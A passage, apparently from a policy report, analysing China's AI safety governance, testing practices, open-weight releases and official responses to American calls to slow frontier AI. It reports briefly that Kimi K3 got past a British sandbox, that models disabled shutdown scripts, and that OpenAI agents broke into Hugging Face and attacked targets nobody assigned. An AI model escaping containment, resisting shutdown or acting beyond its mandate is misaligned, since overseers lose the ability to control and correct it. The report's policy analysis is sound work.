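The framework covers much more than frontier risks. OhmyNews lists illegal content, "cognitive warfare", threats to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions among the dangers that appear in it but not in American documents. TC260 also classed foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. All of these can count as *anquan*, so the framework's length is a poor measure of how much Chinese officials worry about runaway AI.

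Nor did TC260 put safety above growth. In the opening principles, it called the promotion of AI innovation and development "the first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence makes the prevention of AI risks "the starting point and the goal", and the paragraph also calls for equal weight on development and safety. Both sides of the argument over whether Beijing puts development before safety can therefore quote it. The wording better supports those who say Beijing does, because this is the country's main document on AI safety and it still puts development first.

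### Whether the framework binds anyone

No developer has to follow the framework. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a guide that regulators can use as a yardstick when they deal with companies. He thought companies would also follow it to win customers' trust. These incentives are strongest where a customer or an inspector can see the result. A hospital buying software may ask whether the software follows the framework, but it has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

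Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing to check models' guardrails and detect polluted training data and back doors in open-source components. Li Yangchun, of a state research institute that helped write the framework, described a plan to combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. If regulators carry out the plan, it would be the first real check on companies' claims about their own models.

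The rules for agents are closest to becoming law. An appendix to the 2026 framework calls on organisations to give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, to have a person approve high-risk actions, and to cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, says that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first in the world. Three ministries had already named "operational loss of control" as a risk in the opinions on agents they issued in May.

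This progress has limits. A standard for agents governs how companies deploy them and what permissions they receive, but it need not require developers to test before release whether a new model can design a pathogen. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that earlier guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents mention frontier risks only briefly.

### What developers and testers do

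A published framework for frontier risk normally describes a routine for assessing models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, reports that Anthropic, for example, assesses a new model in three stages: preliminary tests, a comprehensive evaluation if the results call for one, and a decision on whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. METR found that such policies usually set thresholds for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or automate AI research.

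The nearest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets out how to monitor and manage frontier risks, and the two organisations also published tests of Chinese and foreign models based on it. The tests ran partly on Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Clark of Anthropic remarked that both the risks tested and the methods had come closer to British and American practice. Until then, Chinese testers had paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception and the spread of weapons knowledge. AI Frontiers nevertheless judged China's work on testing and safeguards to be far less developed than that of the United States and Britain.

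That work shows that Chinese institutions can test for these dangers, but not that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI do so before each release, or that a bad result would delay one.

CAICT is a more official tester. On 10 February 2026 it released a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls its most thorough revision yet. The original, from 2024, tested the content of a model's answers, its resistance to attack and the safety of applications. CAICT added frontier safety tests, which cover self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, and tests for particular settings such as energy. The frontier tests are a change of subject for a body so close to MIIT. Their effect on companies' behaviour depends on whether companies must take them and whether anyone acts on a bad score.

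CAICT presents safety as part of AI Plus. In its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, it described the spread of AI as a "development flywheel" and said that industry needs a "safety kernel" inside that flywheel to grow well over the long term. It conceded that defences for AI systems are still at an exploratory stage and that testing them is becoming harder.

The results of outside tests have been mixed to poor:

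- **Coding models.** A major state-affiliated think tank found in late 2025 that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In a separate report it ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.
- **Kimi K3.** In August 2026 this open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI got past the sandbox, or isolated test environment, of Britain's AI Security Institute.
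- **The risk monitor.** Concordia AI launched a new version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

These results do not rank Chinese models against American ones. American models had also escaped from test environments that summer, so Kimi K3's behaviour is evidence of a shared problem. More capable models also usually score higher on tests of dangerous ability, so a rising risk index can reflect better models as well as weaker safeguards. The finding on coding models is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the safeguards themselves and comes from a Chinese institution with no obvious motive to embarrass Chinese companies.

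University research on these dangers looks stronger. In late 2025, Chinese scientists published papers on safer models for protein design, measuring the risk that agents copy themselves, defending models against malicious retraining, and making a model forget harmful knowledge. These are some of the right problems to study in a country that releases powerful models openly, but developers still have to apply the findings.

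### Whether a shortage of chips explains the gap

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. A developer short of chips may use most of them to train models and serve customers, leaving few for safety research. If this is the main reason Chinese developers do little safety work, the cause is more American trade policy than Chinese priorities.

The explanation fits some kinds of safety work better than others, because they need very different amounts of computing power.

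- Writing and publishing a safety framework needs none. Magic, an American start-up far smaller than Alibaba or Tencent, is on METR's list. DeepSeek would not have needed a single chip to sign the 2025 commitments.
- Asking a finished model whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen is cheap compared with training it. Chinese chatbot companies already maintain large question banks for their content tests, and a few hundred questions on weapons would add little to the bill.
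- Long tests of agents, in which a model works for hours on a simulated cyberattack, cost more.
- Experiments that retrain large models many times to see which methods make them safer can be very expensive, and here a shortage could do serious damage.

A shortage of chips may therefore explain some of the missing safety research, but it can't explain the missing frameworks or the absence of red lines in the commitments. It also doesn't explain why companies cut back on safety rather than other work. A company that uses its chips to build a new companion app or coding assistant has chosen to put those products ahead of safety research.

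The monthly number of frontier safety papers rose as chips became more plentiful, but much more slowly than China's AI computing power. This comparison is only a rough test, because the national total includes data centres that frontier laboratories never use, and many of the papers come from universities. The share of its chips that each developer gives to safety would settle the matter, but developers in China and elsewhere seldom publish it.

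### Open weights and the problem of recall

Many leading Chinese models have open weights, which suits AI Plus well. A hospital or small factory can run such a model on its own machines, adapt it to its work and keep its data on site.

According to *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and in July 2025 five of its ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The report cites an estimate that open-source software could eventually contribute about 2.2 per cent of national output worldwide, but cautions that few studies have measured the economic effect of open-weight AI itself.

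There is also a safety case for openness. Researchers can inspect an open model without its maker's permission, and security teams can adapt it for defence. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name abroad), to analyse what the OpenAI agents had done. Blocking all questions about hacking also hinders people responding to an attack, and more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for this analysis.

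The argument against is that nobody can take back a published model. Companies could switch off their AI companions when regulators objected. But if a published model turned out to give real help with a biological weapon, the CAC could order its developer to stop offering it, and thousands of copies would still remain on computers around the world. The May opinions ask developers to build in a way to interrupt agents, but a person running an agent on their own copy of a model could remove it.

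The two sides differ mainly over how far open models lag behind closed ones and what defenders can do in the meantime. Publishing an open model adds little danger if criminals could already do the same things with other tools, but much more if it is the first to give everyone a dangerous new ability. Open models now catch up with closed ones in a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary*, so there is little time to prepare defences. Biological defences are especially slow to build. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer work between AI safety institutes and bodies such as the chemical weapons watchdog. It also recommends that developers rethink how they release open models.

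The Centre for Future Generations proposes releasing models in tiers, with openness depending on a model's demonstrated safety and the setting in which people will use it. Developers could publish a modest model freely but hold back a very capable one until tests showed that its safeguards survive tampering. If China adopted this approach, release would depend on the test results. The December 2024 commitments require only appropriate safety measures for open-source work, and TC260's framework is advisory, so neither obliges a company to keep its weights private.

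The clearest sign of restraint in 2026 came from a company, Z.ai. In September Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face had used, in stages. Such releases usually give a small group access first and widen it gradually, which leaves time to find dangers before publication becomes irreversible. Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments when other Chinese developers did not, so its caution may not be typical. A competitor that published its weights on the first day would win users sooner and would be doing what the State Council encourages under AI Plus.

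## How Chinese leaders reconcile speed with safety

Chinese leaders argue in speeches and Party journals that they do not have to choose between spreading AI quickly and keeping it safe, because each goal helps the other. They make four recurring arguments, some of which require much more safety than others.

### Coordinating development and security

The most official formula is "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The verb 统筹 means managing several things under a single plan. Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence service as minister of state security, explained the formula in April 2026 in Qiushi, the Party's leading theory journal. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, Chen (2026) calls it a major principle of how the Party governs and says the Party's Fourth Plenum made it one of the principles that economic and social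 development must follow until 2030.

The formula covers the whole economy, and its "security" means far more than safe AI. According to China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, Beijing has steadily widened the term to include data, food, energy, biology and low-altitude flight. China Policy links the formula's promotion to leaders' belief that they face the most dangerous environment since the reform era. If so, planners adopted the formula at least partly to make growth leave room for security, and treating it as mere cover for growth is unfair.

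The Chinese government applied the idea to AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative's Chinese text calls for countries to give development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). It also makes protecting society's security and respecting people's rights and interests a precondition (前提) for developing AI. That is stricter than equal weight, because a developer has to meet a precondition before going ahead.

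Official writers also describe security as an escort (护航), like the naval ships that protect a convoy so that it reaches port. The word is in the titles of Chen's essay and a June 2026 People's Daily article, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, which quotes Xi telling officials to study and prevent AI's potential risks. People who think of safety this way will like measures that keep AI products running without accidents, but may struggle to see why anyone would turn back from developing AI.

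In her contribution to *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a set of translated policy texts with commentary, Arcesati describes security and development as "at once reinforcing and competing". The official formula expresses how they reinforce each other much more clearly than how they compete.

### Falling behind as a danger

A second argument is that slow development is unsafe because a country without advanced AI can't defend itself. Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the internet security company Qihoo 360, put it most bluntly when he called falling behind the biggest security risk in AI. The remark comes from a weak source, a short item on the American investment site Insider Monkey. Zhou belongs to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government but does not set policy. His company also stands to benefit if the government agrees with him.

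Xi has taken a milder position, treating a technological lag as a serious weakness without ranking it above every other danger. At the Politburo study session of April 2025, he warned of unprecedented risks but also told officials to face China's gaps in AI squarely and redouble their efforts, according to the translation in Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security*. He wanted China to keep the initiative in both developing and governing AI.

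Chen, the security minister, came closer to Zhou's position in a second essay, published in September 2026. He listed foreign restrictions on technology among six risks that AI brings. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the security measures he recommended included more research on AI chips, development frameworks and software, and faster construction of data pools and computing networks.

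The argument is sound for some dangers. Defenders need capable AI to find software flaws before attackers do, and Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model after the July 2026 intrusion shows that a good model can help. A government that relies on foreign models also risks losing access to them. But owning a powerful model doesn't make it easier to control, so the argument hardly applies to accidents. The same argument can also be made in Washington, where each Chinese advance becomes a reason to speed up.

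Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said on 17 September 2026 that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the frontier risks that American companies describe, and should accelerate until they can. The Taiwanese site NOWnews reports that he also complained that Huawei cannot make enough AI computing equipment to meet demand, so he is not a neutral judge. A month earlier, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had got past the British institute's sandbox, so at least one Chinese developer already had a frontier risk to examine. Companies that wait until they notice a danger before building protection against it may have to build it in a hurry.

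### Brakes and the accelerator

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, offered the most memorable argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He was answering a question from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, about how AI could serve humanity, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025).

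Ding compared AI to driving on a highway. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025), published in China Daily, quotes him as saying that a driver without control of the brakes "can't confidently press the accelerator". In the Geopolitechs translation, which is almost the same, he also says that China tries to pursue progress while maintaining stability and to keep innovation to the "right degree". Ding hoped that AI would be Ali Baba's cave, full of treasure, and not Pandora's box. MIRI included his remarks in its memo of promising signals.

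Ding presented working brakes as a condition for going fast. Taken literally, his comparison means that a driver whose brakes don't work should stay off the accelerator. China's controls work quite well on chatbots that discuss politics, but they are still mostly voluntary for models that could help with cyberattacks or escape their test environments. By Ding's reasoning, China should go slowly with those models until it has better controls. But an official who wants to go faster and believes the existing rules are good enough can also use the comparison, because Ding did not say how anyone should test the brakes.

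Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, made a similar point in December 2026, when he said that strict safety requirements in civil aviation don't prevent innovation, according to a Russian report on 72news.ru relaying the South China Morning Post. He is right about aviation, but aircraft need approval before they carry passengers, and regulators can ground a whole type after a crash. A similar system for AI would include compulsory tests of dangerous abilities before release and a way to withdraw a model afterwards, and China has neither for its most capable open-weight models.

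### Letting a technology grow first

The fourth argument is that detailed rules written too early may forbid useful products and miss the real harms. When officials call for "inclusive and prudent" regulation, as the State Council did in item 14 of the August 2025 directive, they mean that regulators should leave a new industry some room at first and tighten the rules as they learn what goes wrong.

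AI companions are the best recent example. The State Council asked for more of them in August 2025, and the government restricted them within a year.

Beijing did not follow this order for political content. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, points out that China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, already required providers to uphold core socialist values and prevent content that incites subversion. Officials had seen very little Chinese generative AI in use when they wrote the rule, but they knew what they wanted to prevent.

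A government that lets a technology grow first and tightens regulation later needs a trigger for tightening. The rules on AI companions include one, requiring a new assessment when a service reaches a million registered users. For the most capable models, the trigger would have to be a capability, such as being able to guide an amateur through a dangerous experiment. CnAISDA called for such thresholds, but the Chinese companies' safety commitments left them out. Without them, "inclusive and prudent" regulation of frontier models could remain in its first, permissive phase until something goes badly wrong.

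### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Outsiders usually learn what Xi thinks about AI from short summaries of closed Politburo sessions. In July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai himself, and the government published the whole address. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, begins with four questions for humanity, among them how to get along with "thinking machines" and how to keep decisions secure when algorithms take part in them. He then makes four observations, in this order:

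1. Countries should be open and pursue growth through innovation. AI is a new engine of the world economy and a "rare, historic opportunity".
2. They should become more aware of risk and keep AI secure and controllable.
3. AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations.
4. Countries should govern AI together, with an important role for the United Nations and help for developing countries.

Of the four observations, growth comes first and risk second, but the two are almost the same length in the official English, at about a hundred words each. Safety usually ranks lower. In the AI Plus directive, "security and controllability" was the last of five principles.

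In the second observation, Xi asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The State Council had ordered the last three in its directive eleven months before, but Xi states their purpose more strongly, saying these systems should ensure that AI is "always under human control". The final sentence, about a quarter of the observation, is a complaint about foreign export controls. In it, Xi opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others.

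After the four observations, he turns to China's own record, starting with AI Plus. He says China has "embraced AI with open arms" and actively advanced the initiative, and that smart devices in countless homes have improved people's lives. "At the same time", he says, the country puts great emphasis on safety and keeps improving its laws, policies and ethical principles so that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability".

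Xi's image of the horse is similar to Ding's image of the car. In both, the controls serve the journey, and the traveller goes fast. Xi doesn't say when the rider should slow to a walk, although slowing down is one of the few options for a rider who loses control of a galloping horse.

Near the end of the speech, he says that governments should make their oversight precise and effective and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati of MERICS, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general.

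Xi did not define loss of control, name a body to prevent it or set a date. He was much more specific about spreading AI, saying that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars and help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. However, a speech to foreign guests is a natural place to announce aid, and measures against loss of control are harder to quantify.

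Two days after the speech, the state news agency Xinhua took up the warning in a commentary on risk awareness and control, the second in a series on Xi's proposals for governing AI.

### How three analysts read it

Because "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, Arcesati thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. She found one hint that they might. Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones (内生和衍生风险), and inherent risks could include design flaws that make a model behave unpredictably. But an essay in the Party's top theory journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as people keeping their own judgement and power in a world full of AI. People could lose that kind of control even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

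Lu of Eurasia Group focused more on where safety appeared in the speech. It had usually come at the bottom of leaders' remarks or in a brief catch-all reference. She noted that Xi had also given it more substance at a science and technology conference a few days earlier. She attributed the change to China's progress. When Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she argued, China can't claim to lead the world on AI without addressing the fears of foreign audiences. Lu left open whether the shift was sincere or opportunistic.

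Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology research at Trivium China, made the most definite prediction. She expected tighter regulation, starting with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. She also noted that Xi had reaffirmed China's support for open source, even though powerful open models are riskier to publish. In her view, Beijing sees a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

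The three disagree more about why Chinese leaders use this language than about what it says. If Lu is right, leaders' concern should grow as Chinese models improve, and it may be strongest when they address foreigners. On Arcesati's reading, the government may sincerely worry about control but mean something different by it than researchers in San Francisco do. Schaefer expects consequences for Chinese companies whatever the leaders' reasons.

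Later events partly support each of them. The September 2026 version of the safety framework describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, so at least some officials worry about how the models themselves behave, which is more than Arcesati could confirm in July. The mandatory standard for agents, then in preparation, and the plan for outside checks on companies' assessments both fit Schaefer's forecast of tighter rules, but neither was yet a rule about which models a company may release. Arcesati had also seen media reports that China might restrict access to its open-source models, but couldn't tell whether the motive was safety or fear of losing know-how.

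### The security minister's six risks

Chen, the leadership's security chief, described AI to a domestic audience in an essay published on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, a magazine that the CAC manages. Cowhig (2026), who translated its first part, quotes Chen's summary of Xi's policy, in which innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Chen then lists six risks, most of which a Chinese finance site reprinted in his words.

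1. **Political security.** Hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and fight a "cognitive war" against China.
2. **Cyberattack.** Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that finding software flaws has become an industrial process.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users feed sensitive information into foreign products. He also mentions OpenClaw, the agent that several Chinese districts had offered to subsidise that spring.
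4. **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries use "national security" as a pretext for entity lists, technology controls and closed-source systems.
5. **Disorder in society.** Opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law often lags behind.
6. **War.** AI is changing how armies fight, and Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

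The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report, called Chen's article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses AI's dangers, and noted that he sees them mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and rivalry. The six dangers he lists include neither AI escaping human control nor biological weapons. A minister of state security would naturally start with enemies, and he may think runaway models are a matter for technical agencies. Still, he published the list eight weeks after Xi had warned of loss of control, in a magazine for the officials who regulate AI.

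This somewhat supports the suspicion that Chinese leaders talk about loss of control mostly to foreigners. The evidence is mixed, though, because the framework TC260 released to a domestic audience the next day covers loss of control in detail.

Chen began his account of the political risk with how widely AI had been adopted. By June 2026, he wrote, more than 500 million people in China used AI products, and models handled over 140 trillion tokens a day. Other official figures for that month are much higher, so his were probably out of date. He therefore saw mass use as part of the danger, but he did not propose to reduce it. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that his first remedy was to uphold the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data. Next came cooperation between departments on AI security, then a regulatory platform and better early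 warning, and finally more research, legislation, public campaigns and international cooperation.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gave English readers a milder impression. Its headline and summary stressed a risk control system and the failure of laws to keep up with technology, but left out the fight against hostile forces.

### AI Plus abroad

Chinese leaders also argue to developing countries that every country should benefit from AI. This extends the idea behind AI Plus, that every industry and household should benefit. The initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, according to *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* by Ren (2025), who teaches international politics at Fudan University in Shanghai. China then published a plan in September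 2024 to help other countries build their AI capacity, and in July 2025 it proposed an international AI organisation with headquarters in Shanghai (Ren, 2025). Xi announced in his July 2026 speech that this body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), had been established.

China has also launched an AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative. On the day of Xi's speech, the NDRC, which coordinates AI Plus at home, and other departments issued an action plan for AI cooperation. It covers eight areas, from data and computing power to governance and ethics (Global Times, 2026). The departments want to deepen "AI+" cooperation, share open-source AI more widely and use AI agents in science, factories, hospitals, schools, farms and government, most of which the 2025 directive also covers. They also promise closer cooperation on AI security.

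The case for wider access is serious. Wang and Jiang, two research assistants at a Fudan centre for AI governance, point out that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, while many developing countries lack infrastructure and pay high prices. In an interview in the newsletter Pekingnology, Yang Qiaochu told the government adviser Xue Lan that 29 countries, most of them from the Global South, had responded to China's initiative, and suggested that these countries might worry first about being left behind. Xue agreed that few countries can build large models, which require expensive computing power and specialised staff.

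China also has its own interests here. Schaefer describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over the rules for AI and to bring the Global South onto Chinese technology. She finds the offer more attractive than earlier ones but won't be convinced until a broader range of countries joins. Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* says that Chinese open-source models such as DeepSeek offer developing countries a way forward. It describes China's aim with rich countries as dialogue on risks and ethics, and calls the agenda with the Global South "even more pressing".

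If access to AI is a right, then anyone who restricts it is responsible for the people who go without. Xi warned in his speech against "new historical injustice in AI". Treating access as a right makes it easier to condemn American chip controls, as well as any future agreement among rich countries to hold back their most capable models. A poor country that expects AI to help with food and medicine might well side with China.

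But access and safety can conflict here too. A model that helped amateurs make a pathogen would endanger people in Lagos or Dhaka as much as people in Shanghai, and Nigeria and Bangladesh would have fewer laboratories and hospitals to respond to an outbreak. Some limits on spreading such a model would protect the countries that China wants to help. Xi did not say how to tell a reasonable security measure from an "overstretched" one. China Policy notes that Beijing has widened its own idea of national security for years.

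Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, raises a related doubt about China's promise to respect other countries' approaches to AI. Taiwan is developing a language model on local data to depend less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that, despite its calls for cultural diversity.

### Which goal gives way

The formulas are easy to follow when a measure serves both development and safety. Testing an industrial model before it runs a furnace, for example, makes the factory safer and probably more profitable. The formulas are harder to apply when the two goals conflict, as when a laboratory has an excellent model that might be dangerous and a competitor is about to release a similar one.

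| Text | What it says | What follows in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Equal weight, with social security as a precondition | Development waits until it meets the precondition |
| Ding at Davos, January 2025 | No confident acceleration without good brakes | Slow down if the brakes are poor |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Speed and stability together | No answer |
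| Chen's essay, September 2026 | Innovation drives, security is the baseline | Development stops at the baseline, wherever that is |
| TC260's framework, September 2026 | Innovation is the first priority, and the paragraph also asks for equal weight | Either side can quote it |

Three of the five can support a rule that safety wins beyond some point, so the official doctrine does not simply put speed first. In principle, a government does not trade away a "baseline" for growth, but none of the texts specifies where the baseline lies for a frontier model or who would measure it. In practice, the baseline is clearer on some subjects. It rules out criticism of the Party and, since 2026, virtual girlfriends for 15-year-olds. In the October 2026 guidelines, the leadership also threatened to punish officials for wasteful investment.

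Some Chinese experts do rank the two goals. Gao Wen, who sits on the national strategic advisory committee for AI, said in December 2026 that development is the main thing and that fears alone should not lead to restrictions on it. He would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits of their design. This narrow rule would cover a model that rewrote its own instructions but might not cover one that helped a terrorist as instructed.

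Zeng Yi, whose warnings about extinction appear in MIRI's memo, takes the opposite view of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In February 2026 he told a People's Daily commentator that safety should be the top priority. China Daily printed excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. State media will evidently publish the case for going slowly when it is presented as a scientist's opinion.

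Leaders elsewhere also say that safety and growth go together. In the title of its press release about the renamed AI Security Institute, the British government promised to tackle risks "to unleash growth". Politicians gain little by saying in advance which of two popular goals they would sacrifice.

China is more unusual in who decides how to balance speed and safety. To "coordinate" two goals under one plan, someone has to control the plan, and Chen's first remedy for AI's dangers was the Party's overall leadership. When the goals conflict, the top leaders decide case by case and can change their minds without breaking any rule they have published. This could benefit safety, because a Politburo convinced of a catastrophic danger could act within days, much as the authorities got AI functions switched off for the 2025 university entrance exam.

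Until then, city officials and laboratory directors have to guess how to balance speed with safety. This is fairly easy for political content, where the penalties are known. For models with dangerous scientific abilities, their guidance is a 70 per cent target from the State Council and a metaphor about a horse.

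## Beijing's answer to American calls for a slowdown

The formulas about brakes and horses give no guidance on what to do when speed and caution conflict. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies raised that question directly by proposing that developers improve their most capable models more slowly. Chinese officials, newspapers and advisers responded over the next three months, as did President Trump.

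### What Dario Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that gaining even a year or two would give researchers time to make a disaster much less likely.

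Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
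3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side is complying.

According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the third step has four levels for China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours.

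Amodei also wanted Washington to hold Chinese developers back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

These demands are part of his argument for slowing down, because a bigger lead gives American companies more time to work on safety. If they are a year ahead, they can spend up to a year on it without losing first place. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, Carnegie, 2026) quotes his warning that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead" its companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. The reasoning is coherent from an American point of view, but to officials in Beijing it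 could easily look like a request to give up chips now in return for talks later.

### The first replies from Beijing

On Monday 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about calls to slow frontier AI and fears that a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. The Argentine newspaper Ámbito's *China se distanció de las alarmas de EEUU sobre la IA* reports that he also said China already supervises AI under its cybersecurity laws, and offered to work with other countries on cybersecurity risks.

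The question to Guo had combined a safety proposal with a warning about China, and he responded to the warning. He did not deny that AI is dangerous, and in these remarks he never said whether China should slow down. On the same day, TC260 released the version of its safety framework that describes models escaping from their tests. Rao (2026) noted in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the security minister's essay on the risks of AI had come out the same weekend.

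State newspapers were harsher. Before Guo spoke, Global Times had already accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI through technological barriers and to shut the country out of global AI governance. It also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. That could be true if Chinese laboratories find safety methods that others need, or if isolation makes them less careful, but it is a reason to include China and has no bearing on how fast anyone should develop AI.

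A Global Times article also called the essay a "Cold War script". Alberto attributes a version of that phrase to Xi in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but it came from the newspaper.

Two days after Guo's reply, Global Times published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts claimed that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said companies that are ahead and finding it harder to stay there want everyone else to slow down. He predicted that none of them would really slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking.

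The experts are right that Amodei and the American officials who opposed him all want the United States to stay ahead, but that doesn't mean the safety concerns are a pretext. The two American camps disagreed about whether companies need outside supervision, and if Amodei had wanted only to slow China, he would have had little reason to open his own company to outside evaluators. Ma's prediction also looks doubtful. By December both Amodei and Altman were saying that their companies had slowed some of their work, although outsiders can only partly check this.

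Reactions outside the official outlets were calmer. Zhuang and Sheehan found much of the Chinese technology and policy community sceptical, either of Amodei's motives or of whether a slowdown could work, but they distinguish this scepticism from rejection. Some influential members of that community said in private conversations, which readers cannot check, that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Zhuang and Sheehan say clearly that the wider community is not embracing the idea. Still, officials who wanted to reconsider would find some experts ready to help them.

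### Washington also refused

President Trump rejected the slowdown at almost the same time as Beijing. On the Monday of Guo's briefing, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax" and that the United States must beat China. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they build, but also thought staying ahead was important.

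The two governments therefore gave similar answers on speed but different ones on danger. Trump denied that there was much to fear, while Guo did not, and Chinese regulators published warnings about the dangers the same day. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. TC260's framework may be the closest either government came to Amodei's view of how serious the risks are.

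American officials justify their position partly by what they expect China to do. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. In his experience, many people in the American AI industry say China won't slow down while admitting that they know little about the country. A Chinese official could make the same argument about America, and Trump's remarks would be good evidence that America won't slow down.

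### The Hong Kong forum

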